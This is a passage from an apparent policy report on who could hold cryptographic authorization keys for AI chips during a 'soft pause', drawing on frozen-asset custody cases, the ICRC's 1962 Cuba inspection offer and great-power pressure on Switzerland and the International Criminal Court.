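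The Fund may also make smaller payments in the meantime, for example for imported electricity or Afghanistan's arrears at international lenders. By September 2023 it had made no such payments and had spent only a little of its interest on running costs. The board planned to meet in the fall of 2025, according to the Afghan Fund (2025), but did not meet until 16 June 2026, when it approved a disbursement policy almost four years after the Fund's creation. The decisions published by the Afghan Fund (2026) include no payment to help Afghans. With interest, the Fund's assets had reached 4.11 billion dollars by the end of 2025.

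In *Do Afghan lives matter?*, Niland (2026) urged the Fund to finally recapitalize the central bank. In November, the Taliban's economy minister asked the head of the UN mission in Kabul to help get the frozen reserves released, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026).

Ahady defended the board in a 2023 interview with SIGAR, saying it had at least preserved the assets, which was a great part of its purpose. He has a point, because the other 3.5 billion dollars stayed in the United States, where families of people killed on 11 September 2001 have been trying to collect it as compensation from the Taliban. A judge ruled against them in 2023, but in October 2026 the attorneys general of 30 states asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets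 for 9/11 victims* (2026). The Fund has preserved its money well but has not yet shown that it can spend any of it.

### The Iranian money in Qatar

In September 2023 the United States and Iran agreed to exchange five prisoners each. As part of the deal, $6 billion that South Korea owed Iran for oil moved from Korean banks to accounts in Qatar. Qatar had mediated the exchange, its banks were stable, and South Korea was glad to be rid of the problem, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026).

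Under the rules, Iran could use the money only for food, farm goods, medicine and medical devices, and the Iranian government and Iranian companies could not receive any of it directly, according to the law firm Katten. Approved vendors would supply the goods under the US Treasury's oversight.

Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel on 7 October. Less than a week later, a senior Treasury official announced that the United States and Qatar had agreed to keep Iran from using the money, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. Members of both parties in Congress had demanded this. The American prisoners were already home, so Iran had nothing left to withhold. A year later the Treasury said the money was still restricted and the department had "strong assurances" from its partners, Jewish Insider (2024) reported.

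The American-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 raised the question again. ANI, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, described a plan for Qatar to buy humanitarian goods ordered by Iran's central bank. Iran's president announced that the $6 billion would be returned to Iran. An American official said Qatar would release it to buy American food, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 30 June, Qatar's spokesman said none of the money had yet gone to Tehran and that its release depended on the negotiations. Qatar added that it only carried out what the two sides agreed and had no authority to decide alone. The accounts were still closed in early July, according to The New Arab.

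Qatar also faced pressure from Iran. In late June, Iran attacked a tanker carrying Qatari crude, according to the Associated Press article *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026).

### Rules, judgment and the strongest party

| Case | Who could order release, and when | Who applied pressure | What happened | Kind of custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak gold at the BIS, 1939 | The Czechoslovak central bank, at any time | German soldiers, on the bank's directors | The BIS moved 23.1 tonnes to a Reichsbank account | Rule-bound: obey the account's owner |
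| Algerian escrow, 1981 | Algeria's central bank, once Algeria certified that 52 hostages had left Iran | Both rivals, facing a change of president | Payment the same day | Rule-bound: one observable condition |
| Fund for the Afghan People, since 2022 | Four trustees, unanimously, for the benefit of Afghans | The United States, through its veto; critics and the Taliban, for release | No payment to help Afghans among the decisions of June 2026; 4.11 billion dollars at the end of 2025 | Discretionary |
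| Iranian funds in Qatar, since 2023 | Qatar, for approved humanitarian purchases; in practice only with American consent | Congress and the US Treasury; Iran, for release | Accounts still closed in early July 2026 | Rule-bound on paper, at American discretion in practice |

The rules worked in the Algerian case because the United States and Iran both still wanted the deal when it came due, and because they carried out their sides of it almost simultaneously. Once the money had left the escrow account, Reagan could not freeze it again. In 2023, Iran gave up its prisoners while the money was still in an account that the United States could get closed. A country that installed locks on all its chips before its rival had started would be in Iran's position in 2023. Two wary governments would want to install the locks in stages, at the same pace.

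The Qatari case is more troubling for a rule-bound key holder because nobody had to forge or coerce an instruction. The United States persuaded Qatar not to apply the written conditions, which remained unchanged. Qatar hosts a large American air base and had little reason to defy Washington over Iran's humanitarian funds. Pressure on a key holder in Switzerland would have to work through the Swiss state and its banks.

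The Afghan Fund is the only one of the four with real discretion, and here too the American veto has mattered most. SIGAR's account gives no sign that the Swiss trustee tried to force a payment. When a great power has a veto on the board, a neutral trustee can help block a bad decision but cannot get a good one approved without that power's consent.

### Frozen money and unsigned weeks

Custody of money is a poor guide to what happens when a key holder fails to provide its weekly signature. Money stays where it is when a bank does nothing, and may earn interest. Under a 3-of-3 threshold, the chips stop if any one key holder does nothing, and the lost computing time cannot be recovered.

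The Afghan Fund's board met ten times between November 2022 and June 2026. A key holder would have had to sign about 186 times in that period. Algeria's central bank met a tight deadline, but it had to do so only once, and two governments were eager for it to succeed.

A unanimity rule would also affect chips differently from the Afghan Fund, where one trustee's objection keeps the money in place. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one holder's objection would stop the chips. If the holders instead had to agree unanimously to withhold authorization, one of them could prevent a pause. A treaty would have to state whether authorizing or withholding needed the larger majority, and the United States and China might well want opposite answers.

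A soft pause would require a key holder to keep refusing to sign for one to two years, and the Afghan Fund and Qatar have both withheld money for longer than that. But both were doing what the United States wanted, so neither case shows whether a custodian could hold out against a great power that demanded its signature, as might happen during a pause.

Designers could make a key behave more like a bank account by having each signature last longer. If signatures were valid for a year, a fire or a late board meeting would rarely stop any chips, but a refusal to sign might take up to a year to have any effect. Monthly signatures would cut the deadlines from 52 a year to 12, but a dangerous training run could continue for up to a month after the holder decided to stop it.

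## Could the International Committee of the Red Cross hold a key?

The ICRC has no army, no AI industry and no place in any alliance, so it comes closer than any state to the signer without military ties that Buterin asked for. In 1962 it agreed to supply inspectors for ships bound for Cuba as part of a deal between the superpowers, and it later adopted conditions for taking on similar work. Under those conditions, it might accept a rule-bound key if the United States, China and the United Nations all asked it to. It would have strong reasons to turn down a discretionary key, because refusing to sign would anger governments whose permission it needs to reach prisoners and wounded people.

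### A private association with treaty duties

In Swiss law the ICRC is an association, a legal form that local sports clubs also use. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it also has a status equivalent to that of an international organization, which it needs for the work the Geneva Conventions assign to it, such as visiting prisoners of war and tracing missing people.

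The ICRC's highest body, the Assembly, has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens. Existing members choose new ones, and everyone except the president and vice-president is a volunteer. According to the ICRC's *Responsibilities and tasks*, members serve four-year terms, renewable twice, with an age limit of 72. The Assembly sets strategy and approves the budget, while a small Directorate runs the staff and would presumably handle a weekly signature.

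In the ICRC's 1963 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Some Aspects of the Mission of the International Committee*, its then president, Léopold Boissier, defended the rule that all committee members be Swiss. He said warring governments let the ICRC in only because its members came from a small, neutral country with no political ambitions. After the Second World War, the head of the Swedish Red Cross had proposed adding representatives of the national Red Cross societies. According to Bugnion (1995), in *From the end of the Second World War*, it soon became obvious that a multinational committee would split along Cold War lines, and even the proposal's backers came to oppose it. The supervisory commission in Korea, which had two members from each camp, did split along those lines.

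Under this rule, if Switzerland held one authorization key and the ICRC another, Swiss citizens in Bern and Geneva would control both, and anyone able to put pressure on Switzerland could influence both keyholders at once.

The Red Cross principles would also apply to holding a key. Neutrality requires the ICRC to stay out of political and ideological controversies as well as wars. Independence requires it to be able to refuse governments, including the Swiss one. Impartiality requires it to help people according to need, with the most urgent cases first. A device-independent signature satisfies only half of the impartiality principle, because it prevents favoritism but would also prevent the ICRC from sparing a hospital's chips during a soft pause.

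ICRC delegates normally raise abuses in private with the authorities responsible, and the organization goes public only as a last resort. International courts have protected this practice. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness, and the rules of the International Criminal Court contain a similar protection. AI companies might therefore show the ICRC incident reports that they would not give to a government. But if the ICRC withheld its signature because of such a report, those whose chips had stopped would demand to see the evidence, and the ICRC could not show them without breaking confidentiality.

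A 1993 agreement with the Swiss government gives the ICRC immunity from most lawsuits in Switzerland and makes its premises and archives inviolable. Elsewhere, its protection depends on what each country has granted. This would matter if the ICRC stopped a company's chips by mistake and the company sued. Under its statutes, only the ICRC's own assets back its commitments, so any damages would come from money meant for war victims. A treaty on authorization keys would have to give the ICRC immunity for its work as a key holder in every country with covered chips.

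The statutes do not mention controls on technology, but two provisions might allow the ICRC to hold a key. The ICRC may take any "humanitarian initiative" that suits a neutral and independent intermediary. It also carries out mandates from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, whose members include the national societies and the states that have joined the Geneva Conventions. A mandate from the Conference would be safer, since the United States and China both vote there, but it usually meets only once every four years.

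### Thirty inspectors for Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade to keep more from arriving. *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis* (Fischer, 2001) uses American, Soviet, UN and Swiss documents to reconstruct how the ICRC became involved.

On the evening of 25 October, a senior ICRC official took an informal offer of help from Boissier to the UN's Geneva office. The next day in New York, Secretary-General U Thant suggested to the Soviet delegate that UN delegates from neutral countries or ICRC representatives could check that ships reaching Cuba carried no weapons. Western journalists assumed that the Soviet Union, to save face, had asked for the Red Cross. Fischer shows that the proposal was U Thant's and thinks that Boissier probably inspired it. In his Nobel lecture, Boissier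 mentioned only the UN's request. The ICRC now acknowledges, in a history of its work as an intermediary, that it made the first offer and "later pretended the request came from the UN".

Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reached a deal on 28 October. The Soviet Union would remove the missiles under UN supervision, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Somebody still had to make sure that no new weapons arrived once the blockade ended. On 29 October the Soviet negotiator, Vasili Kuznetsov, said that Red Cross representatives could board Soviet ships. The Americans agreed, provided that all the ICRC's personnel were Swiss. The UN's representative in Geneva contacted Boissier that afternoon, and Boissier accepted in principle, but said that the Committee, as the Assembly was then called, still had to approve and that all three parties, including Cuba, had to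 make a formal request.

The Swiss observer at the UN reported to Bern that the first plan needed about 30 inspectors, six for each of five Cuban ports (Thalmann, 1962, *Cable from Swiss observer at the United Nations (Thalmann)*). Fidel Castro ruled it out within two days. He was furious that Khrushchev had settled with Kennedy without telling him, and he refused to let anyone inspect missile sites or ports in Cuba. He left it to the Soviet Union to decide whether to allow inspectors onto its ships on the high seas.

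The Committee debated the request on 31 October and 1 November. According to *Humanitarian action and the pursuit of peace*, a speech by then ICRC president Maurer (2017), the members met in great secrecy at an exclusive club in Geneva's old town. Some feared that the ICRC would lose its neutrality and its ability to help war victims if it took on such a political task. Others thought it morally impossible to refuse when humanity faced nuclear war. Professor Schindler, an international lawyer on the Committee, settled the matter by pointing out that the ICRC could not do its humanitarian work after a nuclear war anyway. He was thinking of what Marcel Junod, an ICRC delegate, had found in Hiroshima in 1945.

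The ICRC sent Paul Rüegger, a former ICRC president, to New York to agree on terms. He met U Thant on 6 November and proposed that the ICRC recruit the inspectors and station them on neutral ships. The UN would instruct and supervise them, so the ICRC would not be directly responsible for the inspections. Teams that could not do their job would report this to UN headquarters. The next day the Americans handed over a list of Swedish ships the ICRC might charter, and the Cuban ambassador accepted inspections outside Cuban waters.

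The Soviet delegates were less encouraging. They considered the blockade illegal and saw no reason for inspections after 10 November, when they expected to finish removing the missiles. Rüegger told them that he needed "a good week" to get his inspectors working.

By then the superpowers had found a way to verify the withdrawal without the ICRC. Soviet crews carried the missiles home on deck with the covers off, and American warships came alongside to count and photograph them. The US Navy made its first check on 7 November, while Rüegger was still visiting the delegations. He had finished negotiating the terms of his mission by 9 November and flew home the next day. No ICRC inspector ever boarded a ship.

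Two rivals that can check each other directly have little need for a neutral party, and the United States and China might likewise prefer to inspect each other's data centers. They would have to decide this before installing the locks, because afterwards their chips would not run without the key holder.

### Objections in Bern and Geneva

The Swiss government disliked the Cuban mission. The foreign minister, Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, told the American ambassador on 1 November that he was uneasy about it. Five days later Willy Bretscher, a liberal member of parliament, attacked the plan in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He wrote that the job belonged to the UN, which could ask neutral states to do it, and that the ICRC would endanger the neutrality its humanitarian work depended on. He also suspected the Soviet Union of trying to make its retreat look like a humanitarian operation.

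Many Swiss citizens had volunteered as inspectors, and the head of the Swiss federal police wanted the ICRC to submit their names for screening before it appointed anyone. An official agreed, in the Swiss Foreign Ministry's *Note for the Division of International Organizations* (1962), that the inspectors had to be "politically unobjectionable". The screening was sensible, but it would have given the Swiss government a say in who served. Officers with access to an authorization key would need much stricter vetting. If they were Swiss, the Swiss security services would be the obvious choice to do it, and Beijing might reasonably wonder whether those services had discussed anything else with the officers.

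In its *Annual Report of the International Committee* (1963), the ICRC conceded that the mission was "outside its traditional humanitarian activity". The argument continued within the Committee. Max Petitpierre, who as foreign minister had worried about joining the Korean commission, was now a member. In October 1963 he asked Boissier for a debate between colleagues who wanted a more dynamic ICRC and those who wanted it to keep to its traditional work.

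The president of the French Red Cross, André François-Poncet, wanted to go much further and proposed a fifth Geneva Convention that would put the ICRC in charge of monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. This role would have been closer to holding an authorization key than the Cuban mission was, because it was a permanent technical job enforcing a limit on dangerous technology. Governments did not take up the proposal, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 gave the ICRC no role.

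The wider Red Cross movement approved of what the ICRC had done. In a 1963 resolution, reprinted in *The Red Cross as a Factor for World Peace* (1966), the movement considered it desirable for the ICRC to help states in conflict with the "proper discharge of the obligations they have undertaken", if those states asked for it simultaneously. This closely resembles the role of a rule-bound key holder. The International Conference of 1965 encouraged the ICRC to help prevent armed conflicts, within its humanitarian mission and in constant liaison with the UN. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2024) reaffirmed its past resolutions on peace.

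### The four conditions

After the Cuban crisis, the ICRC decided to offer its help in a similar case only if four conditions were met: there was a danger of nuclear war, the UN had declared itself unable to intervene, the ICRC's mission would be efficient and within Red Cross principles, and all the parties accepted the mission on the ICRC's terms. Fischer takes these conditions from the official who had accompanied Rüegger.

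**Danger of nuclear war.** If an AI emergency had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, the plain wording of this condition would require the ICRC to decline. But Schindler's argument is broader than the condition, since an AI system that killed people on the scale of a nuclear war would end humanitarian work just as surely. Timing is a harder problem. The ICRC wrote its conditions for a single mission in a crisis, but a key holder would be useful in a crisis only if it had started signing years earlier, when no such danger existed.

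Even the 1962 Cuban mission would hardly have met a strict reading of the condition that the UN be unable to act, since the UN asked for the inspectors and would have supervised them. For a key, the equivalent might be a request from the UN General Assembly, with a statement that no UN body could do the job itself. That statement would be odd if a UN agency held one of the other two keys. A rule-bound ICRC could follow notices from the UN much as its inspectors would have followed UN instructions. A discretionary ICRC, however, might stop the world's covered chips while the Security Council was still debating. Maurer said in 2017 that the ICRC must not do anything that might weaken the UN's authority, and stopping the chips at that point would be a clear example.

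ICRC staff could certainly sign a message every Monday, but hackers broke into the organization's data in 2022, which raises doubts about how well it could guard a secret key. The mission's efficiency would also depend on things the ICRC doesn't control, above all the number of chips without locks. If the ICRC held the key under fixed rules, it would be carrying out an agreement that governments had made, which is a familiar task for it. If it had discretion, it would have to decide whether AI had become too dangerous to continue. Governments, companies and voters disagree fiercely about that, and the Red Cross principle of neutrality requires the ICRC to keep out of political controversies.

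Boissier's lecture implies that the ICRC would need the consent of every country with covered data centers, not only the United States and China, because a device-independent signature affects them all. For the Cuban inspections, the ICRC required every maritime power whose ships called at Cuban ports to accept the plan, since the high seas are open to all. Countries with large merchant fleets had objected to the plan, and Boissier thought they would have dropped their opposition if this condition had been better known.

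That consent would also have to last. The ICRC defines its role as a neutral intermediary as temporary and dependent on the agreement of the parties in dispute. If China withdrew its agreement four months into a pause, the ICRC's usual response would be to step aside. But under a 3-of-3 threshold, the chips would stay off if the ICRC stopped acting, and signing an authorization would give China what it wanted. Governments would need to agree in advance that their consent covered a pause they later regretted, which is a stronger commitment than the ICRC has ever asked of a belligerent.

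The ICRC has been flexible since then, so the conditions are not an absolute bar. In 1994, during the Zapatista uprising in Mexico, it agreed to help organize elections, which Maurer admitted was clearly outside its traditional mandate. In his speech, he gave three limits on such work, none of which requires a danger of nuclear war. The ICRC must respect the UN's primary responsibility, have the agreement of all interested parties, and not endanger its ability to help victims if war comes anyway. A rule-bound key might satisfy the first two. The third is the most serious obstacle for either kind of key.

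### Two weeks in 1962 and every Monday since

The Cuban case gives a rough idea of how fast the ICRC can act. Boissier gave a provisional yes on the day of the request, and the Committee backed him three days later. A discretionary key holder with a Monday deadline would have about that long to decide.

Putting the decision into practice took far longer. Rüegger met U Thant eight days after the request. He told the Soviet delegates on 7 November that he needed a good week, so his teams could not have started before about 14 November, sixteen days after the request. Under a compute authorization scheme that required a signature every Monday, two deadlines would have passed in those sixteen days.

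| Date in 1962 | The ICRC's progress | What the superpowers were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 October | Boissier offers help; U Thant mentions the ICRC to the Soviet delegate | Blockade in force; Khrushchev signals that he may withdraw the missiles |
| 29 October | Boissier accepts in principle | Both accept ICRC inspectors on Soviet ships |
| 31 October–1 November | The Committee debates and agrees to send Rüegger | Soviet troops dismantle the missile sites |
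| 6–7 November | Rüegger meets U Thant and the three delegations | The US Navy makes its first check at sea |
| 10 November | Rüegger flies home | Soviet target date for removing the missiles |
| About 14 November | Earliest likely start for the inspectors | The blockade continues until 20 November |

This comparison is a little unfair to the ICRC. Most of the delay came from obtaining consent and assembling staff, and a key holder would have done both years before an emergency. The ICRC has also shown that it can keep up routine work far more demanding than weekly signing under fixed rules. During the Second World War, its tracing agency built up about forty million index cards and brought news to as many as six thousand families a day.

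Exercising judgment every week would be harder. In 1962 the Committee had to make one decision, about a widely understood danger. A key holder with discretion would have to make 52 decisions a year based on technical evidence. The Assembly's volunteers could not meet for each one, so in practice a few employees would decide whether the world's AI chips ran. The Assembly would probably learn of a refusal at about the same time as the public.

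### The price of blame

The ICRC (2025) documented 130 armed conflicts in 2024, more than twice as many as fifteen years earlier. It can act as an intermediary only if both sides agree. Its annual reports for 2010 to 2019 record 283 instances of it acting as an intermediary, 133 of them between two states. In October 2020 it flew more than 1,000 detainees home across the front lines of the war in Yemen. In 1990, after the war between Iran and Iraq, it acted as an intermediary in the return of more than 75,000 prisoners in one month.

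A government might stop cooperating with all of the ICRC's humanitarian work if it believed the ICRC had crippled its computers or wrongly kept its enemy's computers running. Prisoners with no connection to AI would be the first to suffer.

In 1945 people blamed the ICRC for the deaths of Soviet prisoners of war and for its silence about the concentration camps, and the Soviet government demanded its abolition. Bugnion, a former senior ICRC official, writes that Communist countries then rejected it as a neutral intermediary for more than thirty years of the Cold War. It could not help French prisoners in Indochina, UN prisoners held by North Korea or American prisoners in Vietnam. Its standing began to recover only in 1979, when China and Vietnam each let it visit prisoners after their border war and it began a large relief operation in Cambodia.

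No single decision caused those thirty years of exclusion. Bugnion attributes much of it to Marxist-Leninist doctrine, which did not allow for neutrality between capitalism and communism. He also admits that the ICRC never distanced itself clearly enough from the West on matters such as the American bombing of Vietnam. But the episode shows how long a great power's hostility can last and who suffers from it.

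Schindler would reply that the ICRC cannot help anybody after a catastrophe. This argument was persuasive in 1962, when the danger was immediate and the mission would have lasted weeks. It is weaker for a key held indefinitely, because the ICRC would risk its access to prisoners even in years without a crisis. The argument also supports an ICRC key only if nobody else can do the job. A civilian institution that does not visit prisoners could sign under the same rules, and no prisoners would be worse off if a government turned against it.

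The ICRC could reduce the risk by repeating Rüegger's arrangement, in which the UN would give the instructions and take responsibility for them, but a government that lost most of its AI compute might not care that the ICRC was acting for the UN.

### Signing for weapons it wants to ban

The ICRC has been campaigning for limits on military AI. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in 2027. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that has carried soldiers, by contrast, may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wants human judgment and control over these weapons and a ban on any whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law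 requires.

In a joint appeal that August, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric repeated the call for new rules. They described machines choosing human targets as a "moral red line" that the world was close to crossing. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that the appeal did not ask for a blanket ban on autonomous weapons.

Governments have not agreed to what the ICRC wants. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without launching treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

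This campaign does not breach the ICRC's neutrality, because developing the law of war is part of its mandate and it asks the same of every country. These positions also do not amount to support for a soft pause, because they concern how armies use AI, whereas a pause would limit how much computing power anyone has for any purpose. Still, a government building autonomous weapons could say that the ICRC had already taken a side on AI and would welcome an excuse to withhold its signature.

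Signing could embarrass the ICRC even more, because each weekly signature would also authorize the chips that trained or ran the weapons it wants to prohibit. If such a weapon killed a crowd of civilians, reporters would soon point out that the ICRC had authorized the chips that week. The ICRC could reply that it had only kept a general service running for everyone. That argument is legally sound, but it would be uncomfortable for an organization whose delegates might be treating the survivors.

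The ICRC has published nothing on whether it would hold an authorization key, but it has turned down part of a politically valuable task before. In 1982, as Israel prepared to attack Palestinian fighters in Beirut, American mediators arranged for the fighters to leave peacefully. The ICRC agreed to help in order to prevent a bloodbath. When the fighters insisted on keeping their weapons, it concluded that it could not supervise their departure and evacuated the wounded instead. Maurer also said that the ICRC could never join peace negotiations that exclude one of the warring parties. If the United States and its allies set up a key scheme without China, the ICRC would have a similar reason not to take part.

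### Other humanitarian and religious bodies

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, a separate organization also based in Geneva, brings together the national societies. Its membership is far more international than that of the ICRC's Assembly, which might appeal to Beijing. But the American and Chinese Red Cross societies both belong to it, and national societies work as auxiliaries to their own governments. The Federation's members elected an American, Kate Forbes, as president in 2023. Giving the Federation a key would raise the same problem that led the Red Cross to reject a multinational ICRC in the 1940s.

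Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) gets most of its money from private donors, so governments have less influence over it. But it has no special role under the Geneva Conventions, and it publicly speaks out about abuses. Some of its founders had worked for the Red Cross during the Nigerian civil war and disliked having to keep quiet. A government with something to hide would trust it with a key even less than it would trust the ICRC.

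The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is the strongest religious candidate. It can sign treaties like a state, and in its 1929 treaty with Italy it promised to stay out of rivalries between states unless the parties jointly appealed to it. Argentina and Chile did so when they nearly went to war over islands in the Beagle Channel, and papal mediation led to a treaty in 1984, after about six years. Mediation this slow would be less suited to a weekly deadline. A more basic difficulty is that the Holy See recognizes Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, and since 2025 the pope has been an American.

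## How well could a neutral key holder withstand pressure from great powers?

Small states and humanitarian bodies often refuse a great power once. During a soft pause, a key holder would have to keep refusing every week for one to two years, while American and Chinese companies lost money and both countries' armies lost an advantage. No neutral has faced pressure on that scale. In smaller disputes, Switzerland gave way when the United States threatened its largest bank, and it made concessions when American tariffs hit its exports. Other small states have kept policies in place for decades that great powers strongly opposed, usually because voters or a rival power supported the policies.

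### Tariffs

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including 31 percent for Switzerland and 20 percent for the EU (Meier, *Übersicht veloren?*, 2026). The Swiss rate that took effect on 7 August was 39 percent, among the highest for any country (law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, *US-Switzerland-Liechtenstein Framework Announced to Lower Reciprocal Tariffs*, 2025). The United States buys nearly a fifth of Switzerland's exported goods.

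Fourteen weeks later the two governments announced a legally nonbinding framework for a trade agreement. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), the United States would charge 15 percent on most Swiss goods. Switzerland would drop its duties on American industrial goods and encourage at least $200 billion of investment in the United States over five years. When setting its tariffs, the United States would decide for itself whether Switzerland had done enough to encourage this investment. The two countries also planned to cooperate more closely on American sanctions and export controls, which cover advanced AI chips.

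The concessions did not end the dispute. The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026. But in July the United States imposed a 12.5 percent tariff on Swiss goods, this time accusing Switzerland of doing too little against forced labor, according to Le News' *America imposes new 12.5% tariff on Swiss goods* (2026). In November the US trade representative proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent over alleged industrial overcapacity, Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026) reported. A key holder that made concessions to escape a tariff could soon face another on different grounds.

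This dispute was about trade, however, and Switzerland could settle it without giving up any of its neutrality. Swiss exports to the United States grew by more than 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026 despite a 10 percent tariff, so Switzerland can withstand a moderate tariff. It also kept applying its neutrality rules to American overflights and arms purchases in March 2026, when the two governments had hoped to conclude their agreement. But those refusals barely hindered American forces, while American companies would lose most of their AI compute in a week without signed authorizations.

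China could use trade in the same way. In August 2026 it agreed to remove tariffs on 99.8 percent of Swiss exports after a transition, according to Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026). China could suspend those tariff cuts during a pause.

### The end of bank secrecy

Swiss bank secrecy once looked as solid as Swiss neutrality. A 1934 law made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs, and in March 2008 the finance minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, told parliament that foreign governments would break their teeth on bank secrecy.

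The United States put pressure on UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, rather than on the Swiss government. UBS had helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities, and US prosecutors threatened to indict it. The Swiss state had rescued UBS months earlier, and an indictment could have cut the bank off from the dollar system. On 18 February 2009 the Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over data on about 255 clients without waiting for the courts to hear their appeals. UBS also agreed to pay $780 million. The next day the US government sued for information on as many as 52,000 accounts.

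In August the two governments reached a settlement covering about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the existing tax treaty did not cover many of them, so parliament approved the settlement that June and gave it the force of a treaty. In 2013 the lower house rejected a bill that would have let other banks make their own deals with American prosecutors. The government then gave the banks permission one at a time. By 2018 Switzerland was automatically sending account data to dozens of foreign tax authorities.

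The secrecy lasted only about ten years after Merz's boast, even though Swiss law, at least one Swiss court and part of parliament had stood in the way. A treaty that fixed the conditions for a Swiss signature would face the same danger, because a government facing a bank failure could ask parliament to override it. UBS has become an even better target for pressure since it took over Credit Suisse in 2023, with assets roughly twice the size of the Swiss economy.

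But bank secrecy was also hard to defend. It protected tax cheats, and Switzerland's European neighbors wanted to end it as much as the Americans did. A key holder applying a treaty that the United States had signed would have better arguments and probably more support from other countries.

### Access to chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including Ireland, could buy them almost freely, while China and Russia could buy almost none. Switzerland was in the middle group with Austria, Singapore and India. The rule would have limited most countries in that group to about 50,000 chips each through 2027, apart from sales to specially approved companies. A government could double its limit by making an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

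In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said this was partly because the rule had damaged relations with countries in the second tier. Switzerland therefore never had to choose between more chips and its independence, but the rule showed how an American government might present a neutral state with that choice.

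A chip embargo would be a weak way to pressure a neutral state into ending a soft pause. New chips with locks would not run during the pause anyway, so the state would lose little by going without them for a year. It would have more to fear from an embargo after the pause, when its universities and banks wanted to catch up. Threatening an embargo would work better outside a pause, against a discretionary key holder that had started asking companies awkward questions before signing.

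### Sanctions on the signers

A great power can also punish the people who hold the key instead of the state. The United States has done this to officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide. The court had authorized an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American troops, and in 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member, and the Trump administration says the court has no jurisdiction over them.

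By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people under an order that Trump signed in February 2025, according to a practitioner's blog, Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The sanctions freeze property in the United States, but much of the harm happened elsewhere. Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, lost access to his British bank accounts and Microsoft email address and moved to a Swiss email provider, according to Quell's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025). Microsoft later said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV. Judge Nicolas Guillou told Euronews that he had booked a hotel in his native France through the American company Expedia and that the reservation was canceled within hours.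 Courthouse News reported that some of those sanctioned said their families had suffered too.

Foreign companies comply with US sanctions because the United States can punish them too. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions* explains that a foreign bank can be liable if it causes an American to break the rules, and may be sanctioned itself if it gives a sanctioned person material support. A Swiss passport and a Swiss bank account would therefore give a key officer in Geneva little protection.

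On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as promising to ban transactions with it, "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate". For 180 days, until 7 April 2027, a license allows dealings needed to keep the court running. According to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), the State Department presented that period as time for the member states to make progress on American concerns. A key holder given the same period would have about 26 weeks in which to change its mind.

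So far the court has held out. It said the sanctions would not deter it, and three of its judges are suing the US government (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). On 7 December its 125 member states unanimously agreed on terms for talks with Washington but did not adopt the American demands (van den Berg 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). The members may still make concessions, however. Several diplomats had said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states (van den Berg 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). That power is one of Washington's main complaints. The full sanctions have yet to begin.

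Sanctions would work differently on a key holder than on a court. A court whose judges resign can do less, which is what the United States wants. But if a key holder's officers resign during a soft pause, nobody signs and the chips stay off. The United States would have to frighten the officers into staying and signing, or get their employer to replace them with people who would sign. That is harder than driving someone out of a job, unless the officers face death threats like those German soldiers made to the Czechoslovak bankers in 1939.

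Other great powers have weaker tools of this kind. Russia put Khan on a wanted list in 2023, after the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, but that did not lead banks in London to close Khan's accounts. A key holder in Western Europe would have more to fear from American sanctions than from Chinese or Russian ones, and the Chinese government would surely notice this difference.

### The ICRC's donors

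The ICRC is funded by voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. The United States has been its largest donor, giving roughly a quarter of its income in recent years, and most of the other large donors are European. China gives very little. The United States could therefore do the ICRC great harm by withholding money, while China would have to use other means, such as refusing ICRC delegates access to prisoners.

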